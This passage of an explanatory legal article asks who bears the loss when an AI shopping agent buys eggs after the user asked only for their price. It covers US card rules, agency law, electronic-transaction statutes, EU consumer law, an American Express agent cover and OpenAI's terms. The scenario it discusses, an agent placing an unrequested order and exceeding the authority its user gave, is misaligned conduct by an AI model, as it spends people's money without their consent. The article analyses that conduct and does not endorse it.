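| Whose view of the agent's authority matters? | The user's instructions and, for apparent authority, what the shop reasonably believed | The user's instructions |
| How can giving access defeat the claim? | The user also gave authority to make purchases, and the agent exceeded it | The user furnished an access device |
| What does the user owe if the charge is unauthorised? | Probably nothing for an internet order; otherwise up to $50 | Nothing, if nobody lost or stole the card and the user reports the charge within 60 days of the statement |
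| What if it is authorised? | The full amount | The full amount |

If someone's debit card is lost or stolen, their liability for unauthorized transfers is limited to $50 if they report it quickly and can rise to $500 if they report it later. If they still haven't reported it after 60 days, there is no limit on their liability for later transfers that a timely report would have prevented. This could matter to someone whose agent orders eggs every week without telling them.

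Under both regulations, the user should tell the bank straight away that the agent has no authority to use the card. This makes any later orders much easier to dispute, though it may not settle who pays for the first one.

### Does "find" include authority to buy?

Regulation Z leaves the meaning of authority to state and other law, mainly agency law, which covers one party acting for another. *Agentic AI Part II*, an article by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, predicts that courts will ask whether the person or company that deployed an AI system authorised what it did, rather than treat the system as a legal person.

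An agent's actual authority comes from what the user communicated to it, and can include implied authority to take steps the task needs. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) defines apparent authority as a third party's reasonable belief that the agent may act for the principal, the person the agent represents. That belief must come from something the principal said or did, so an agent can't create apparent authority by itself. Suppose a bar owner has let a manager order stock for years, then privately tells the manager to stop. A supplier who doesn't know this can probably still hold the bar to the next order.

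The woman has a strong argument that the agent lacked actual authority to buy, because she asked for a price and the agent could have found it without placing an order. *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, advises businesses to separate the authority to search from the authority to purchase, pay, substitute products or renew. Doing so would make disputes like this one much easier to settle.

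Implied authority is harder to judge when the request is vague. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares this with the familiar computer science problem of acting on incomplete instructions. Asking an agent to "find me a table for Friday" may well imply permission to book one, but asking what a dozen eggs would cost doesn't imply permission to spend $31.43.

The bank replies that the woman made the purchase possible by logging the agent in to a shop that had her card on file. The grocer saw only a known customer ordering to her usual address, and neither the grocer nor the bank could read her message to the agent. The bank argues that because she could have removed the card first, she should bear the loss before two businesses that did nothing wrong.

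The argument that sharing a login authorises a purchase is a serious one, but by the same reasoning the user would have authorised everything else the agent could do with that login. Someone who gives a neighbour a key to feed the cat hasn't agreed to let the neighbour sell the sofa. The agent also needed the login to find the delivered price, as Operator did, so sharing it doesn't show that the user agreed to buy.

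The bank has a stronger argument under apparent authority, because that depends on what the grocer saw. But the doctrine still fits poorly, since the grocer probably thought it was dealing with the woman herself and so wasn't relying on any belief about an agent. A court might still make her pay because she had allowed the grocer to be misled. FBT Gibbons' *The Authority Problem* makes the more general point that an authenticated transaction isn't necessarily an authorised one.

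A user can weaken their own case after the purchase. In agency law, a person who knowingly keeps the benefit of an unauthorised deal may be treated as having approved it, so the user should complain before using the goods.

Terms of service as broad as Instinct's would help a bank argue that the agent had actual authority to place the order. If the user later messaged the agent asking only for cancellation terms, that should narrow its authority for that task, but the user would need the message as proof.

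Someone other than the user may also influence the agent. *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (Lee, 2025) argues that agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with such parties, but that it should be adapted rather than abandoned. For example, if a developer gave the agent a hidden instruction to complete purchases, the user would still appear to be the only principal.

### Contracts made by software

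Every American state except New York, which has its own statute, has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. The act defines an electronic agent as a program that can start an action or respond without review by a person. This definition fits shopping agents fairly well.

Section 14 of the act allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did. The grocer can therefore rely on an order that no human saw. But the section mainly removes the objection that software made the deal, and it doesn't give the software unlimited authority. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 makes this limit clearer because it protects a contract made by an electronic agent only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound. The outcome therefore still depends on whether the agent had authority.

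Section 10 lets an individual escape some mistakes made while dealing with another party's electronic agent. Someone who types 12 cartons instead of one, on a site that gives no chance to correct it, can cancel the effect of the error if they:

- promptly notify the seller that they didn't intend the order
- take reasonable steps to return the goods or follow the seller's instructions
- haven't used the goods or received any benefit from them

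The woman could do all of this and still lose. The section covers errors the individual makes, but here her agent made the error. Most checkouts also have a review page, which gives the buyer a chance to correct mistakes, even if only the agent saw it. She could still rely on the ordinary law of mistake, but that is harder to win when the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake.

Who pays could depend on whether a court treats the software as a tool or an agent. *Agentic commerce*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, discusses two disputes in which the decision-makers treated software as a tool. One was Quoine, about automated cryptocurrency trades in Singapore. In the other, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its website chatbot had told a customer. Neither dispute involved a consumer's agent buying something the consumer had not requested.

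If the shopping agent is the user's tool, the order looks like one the user placed by accident. If the law of agency applies, the user can argue that the agent exceeded its authority. In the Air Canada case, the company that offered the software to the public was held responsible for it, so OpenAI might be too. But Air Canada was also the seller, and OpenAI doesn't sell the goods its agent orders.

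### Order buttons and the right to return

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 requires a shop to make the consumer explicitly acknowledge that an order means paying. An order button must be labelled "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. If the shop breaks this rule, the order doesn't bind the consumer. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Booking.com button marked "Complete booking" and ruled that only the words on the button count, not the rest of the page. The UK's Consumer Contracts Regulations of 2013 contain a very similar rule.

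This rule helps when an agent clicks a vaguely labelled button, because the user may not have to pay, regardless of how the agent interpreted the label. It helps much less when the button is marked "Buy now", because the shop has complied with the rule even though the user never saw the label meant to warn them. The directive requires the consumer to acknowledge the duty to pay, but it doesn't specify whether the consumer's software can do so. Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* notes that in the United States it is similarly unclear whether a retailer can meet its duty to disclose terms by showing them to an AI agent.

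The right to withdraw is more useful because the consumer doesn't have to give a reason. For most goods bought online, it lasts 14 days from delivery. The seller has to refund the price and standard delivery, but not the extra cost of express delivery. The consumer may have to pay the return postage. Since June 2026, EU rules have required online sellers to provide a withdrawal function on their sites.

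| Unrequested order | Can the consumer normally withdraw within 14 days? |
|---|---|
| Kettle or smartwatch | Yes |
| Fresh eggs | No, because they spoil quickly |
| Hotel room for particular dates | No |
| Restaurant table for a particular evening | No |
| Flight | No, because the right doesn't cover passenger transport |
| Video course that starts at once | No, if the consumer expressly agreed to an immediate start and to losing the right |

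So this right would have protected someone in Fowler's position if Operator had bought a kettle, but it would not have covered the eggs. It also does not cover much of what people ask Instinct to do. With the video course, an agent might also tick the box that gives up the right.

Users can also challenge the charge under European payment law. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and equivalent UK rules, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and the bank's record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. The rules don't settle whether giving an agent a shop login amounts to consent, so the agent's authority to buy would still be in dispute.

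American law gives buyers no general right to return online purchases. The federal "cooling-off" rule covers certain sales at a buyer's home or a seller's temporary premises, so the woman would depend on the grocer's refund policy.

### American Express's cover for agents' mistakes

American Express has made the most specific promise to pay for agents' errors. Under American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, its Agent Purchase Protection would refund the full transaction and other reasonable charges that result directly from the mistake. The conditions are fairly strict:

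- The customer must have a US credit card issued by American Express.
- The agent must be registered and use the company's software kit.
- The agent must send American Express a record of what the customer wanted to buy, which the customer has authenticated.
- The purchase must depart from that record.
- The customer must first start a return with the merchant, where possible.

A claim may fail if the customer's request was subjective, such as for the "best" hotel. If the customer authorised a blue kettle for under $40 and the agent bought a red one for $60, the claim should be straightforward.

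The egg order is different because the woman never authorised a purchase. Her agent would have no authenticated purchase intent to send, and the cover requires one. A promise to pay for agents' errors would therefore exclude one of the most obvious errors, buying something when the user only asked a question. She could still use the ordinary dispute process.

It is also unclear whether customers can claim under American Express's protection yet. An American Express executive described it as launched in an interview with This Week in Fintech, and in November 2026 Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* called it the only such protection from a credit card provider. But on its website, American Express says it will offer the protection "in the future" and provide full terms later.

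ChatGPT Wallet is the first product to use American Express's kit for agents. In December, the companies extended the wallet to some ChatGPT Plus subscribers. American Express said purchases would carry the card's usual benefits and protections (Apetrei, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*), but that isn't a promise to cover the agent's mistakes.

### What OpenAI and the shops promise

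OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on the day it launched Wallet, put most of the burden on users. They are "responsible for transactions made on [their] behalf". They must give suitable guidance about purchases, monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment company.

The woman could reasonably argue that an order she never requested wasn't made on her behalf. But another clause makes users responsible for deciding what access, authority and instructions to give the agent, and OpenAI would point to the login. The terms also govern only her relationship with OpenAI, so they can't take away her rights against the bank under Regulation Z or E.

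Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) reports that OpenAI leaves returns and customer service for Wallet purchases to the seller. The card's dispute protection may not help much if an agent buys eggs without the user's approval, because eggs that arrive fresh and on time aren't defective, and the user would need a different ground for complaint.

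A user charged for an order she did not approve could easily find that neither OpenAI nor her bank accepts responsibility. OpenAI's terms direct her to the bank, and the bank may tell her that she authorised the agent. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports that several major banks have warned customers that they may be responsible for a charge if they let an AI buy things and it misunderstood them. That warning concerns people who gave their agents permission to buy, so banks shouldn't apply it automatically to someone who only asked for a price.

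Asking the shop for a refund may be the quickest way to get the money back, but shops in the United States have no general duty to take back unwanted eggs. If the bank sides with the woman, it can reverse the payment through a chargeback, and the shop loses both the money and the eggs. Total Retail expects more chargebacks that merchants will struggle to contest, and some merchants to block agents altogether.

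### Who should bear the loss?

The AI AGENT Act, the Senate bill on delegated authority, is the closest the United States has to a legislative answer. According to Luitel, it would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of what they do, and users would have to be able to limit and revoke the agents' authority. That would help the woman prove what she asked for, but even with that proof, the bill wouldn't necessarily determine who pays.

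In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) argues for deciding in advance who pays, perhaps based on who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The card industry did something similar with chip cards. It made whichever party hadn't adopted the chip pay for certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave shops and banks a strong reason to upgrade.

Wagman's test suggests that the company that runs the agent should pay for the eggs. The company has the user's message, controls the software and can require a confirmation before the agent places an order. The bank and the grocer can't see the message, and the user may not know that the agent is about to order. If the company had to refund every unrequested purchase, it would have a good reason to find the cases where the agent failed to ask for confirmation.

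The main objection to making the company pay is that users would sometimes blame the agent for purchases they had requested and then regretted. The company would need to keep the original messages to contest those claims, and it might ask for approval more often or charge more. Vague requests would still cause disputes, and the user could reasonably bear some of the loss when "get me the deal" could fairly mean "buy it". A request for the price of a dozen eggs isn't vague in that way, so the company that let its agent place the order should refund the $31.43.
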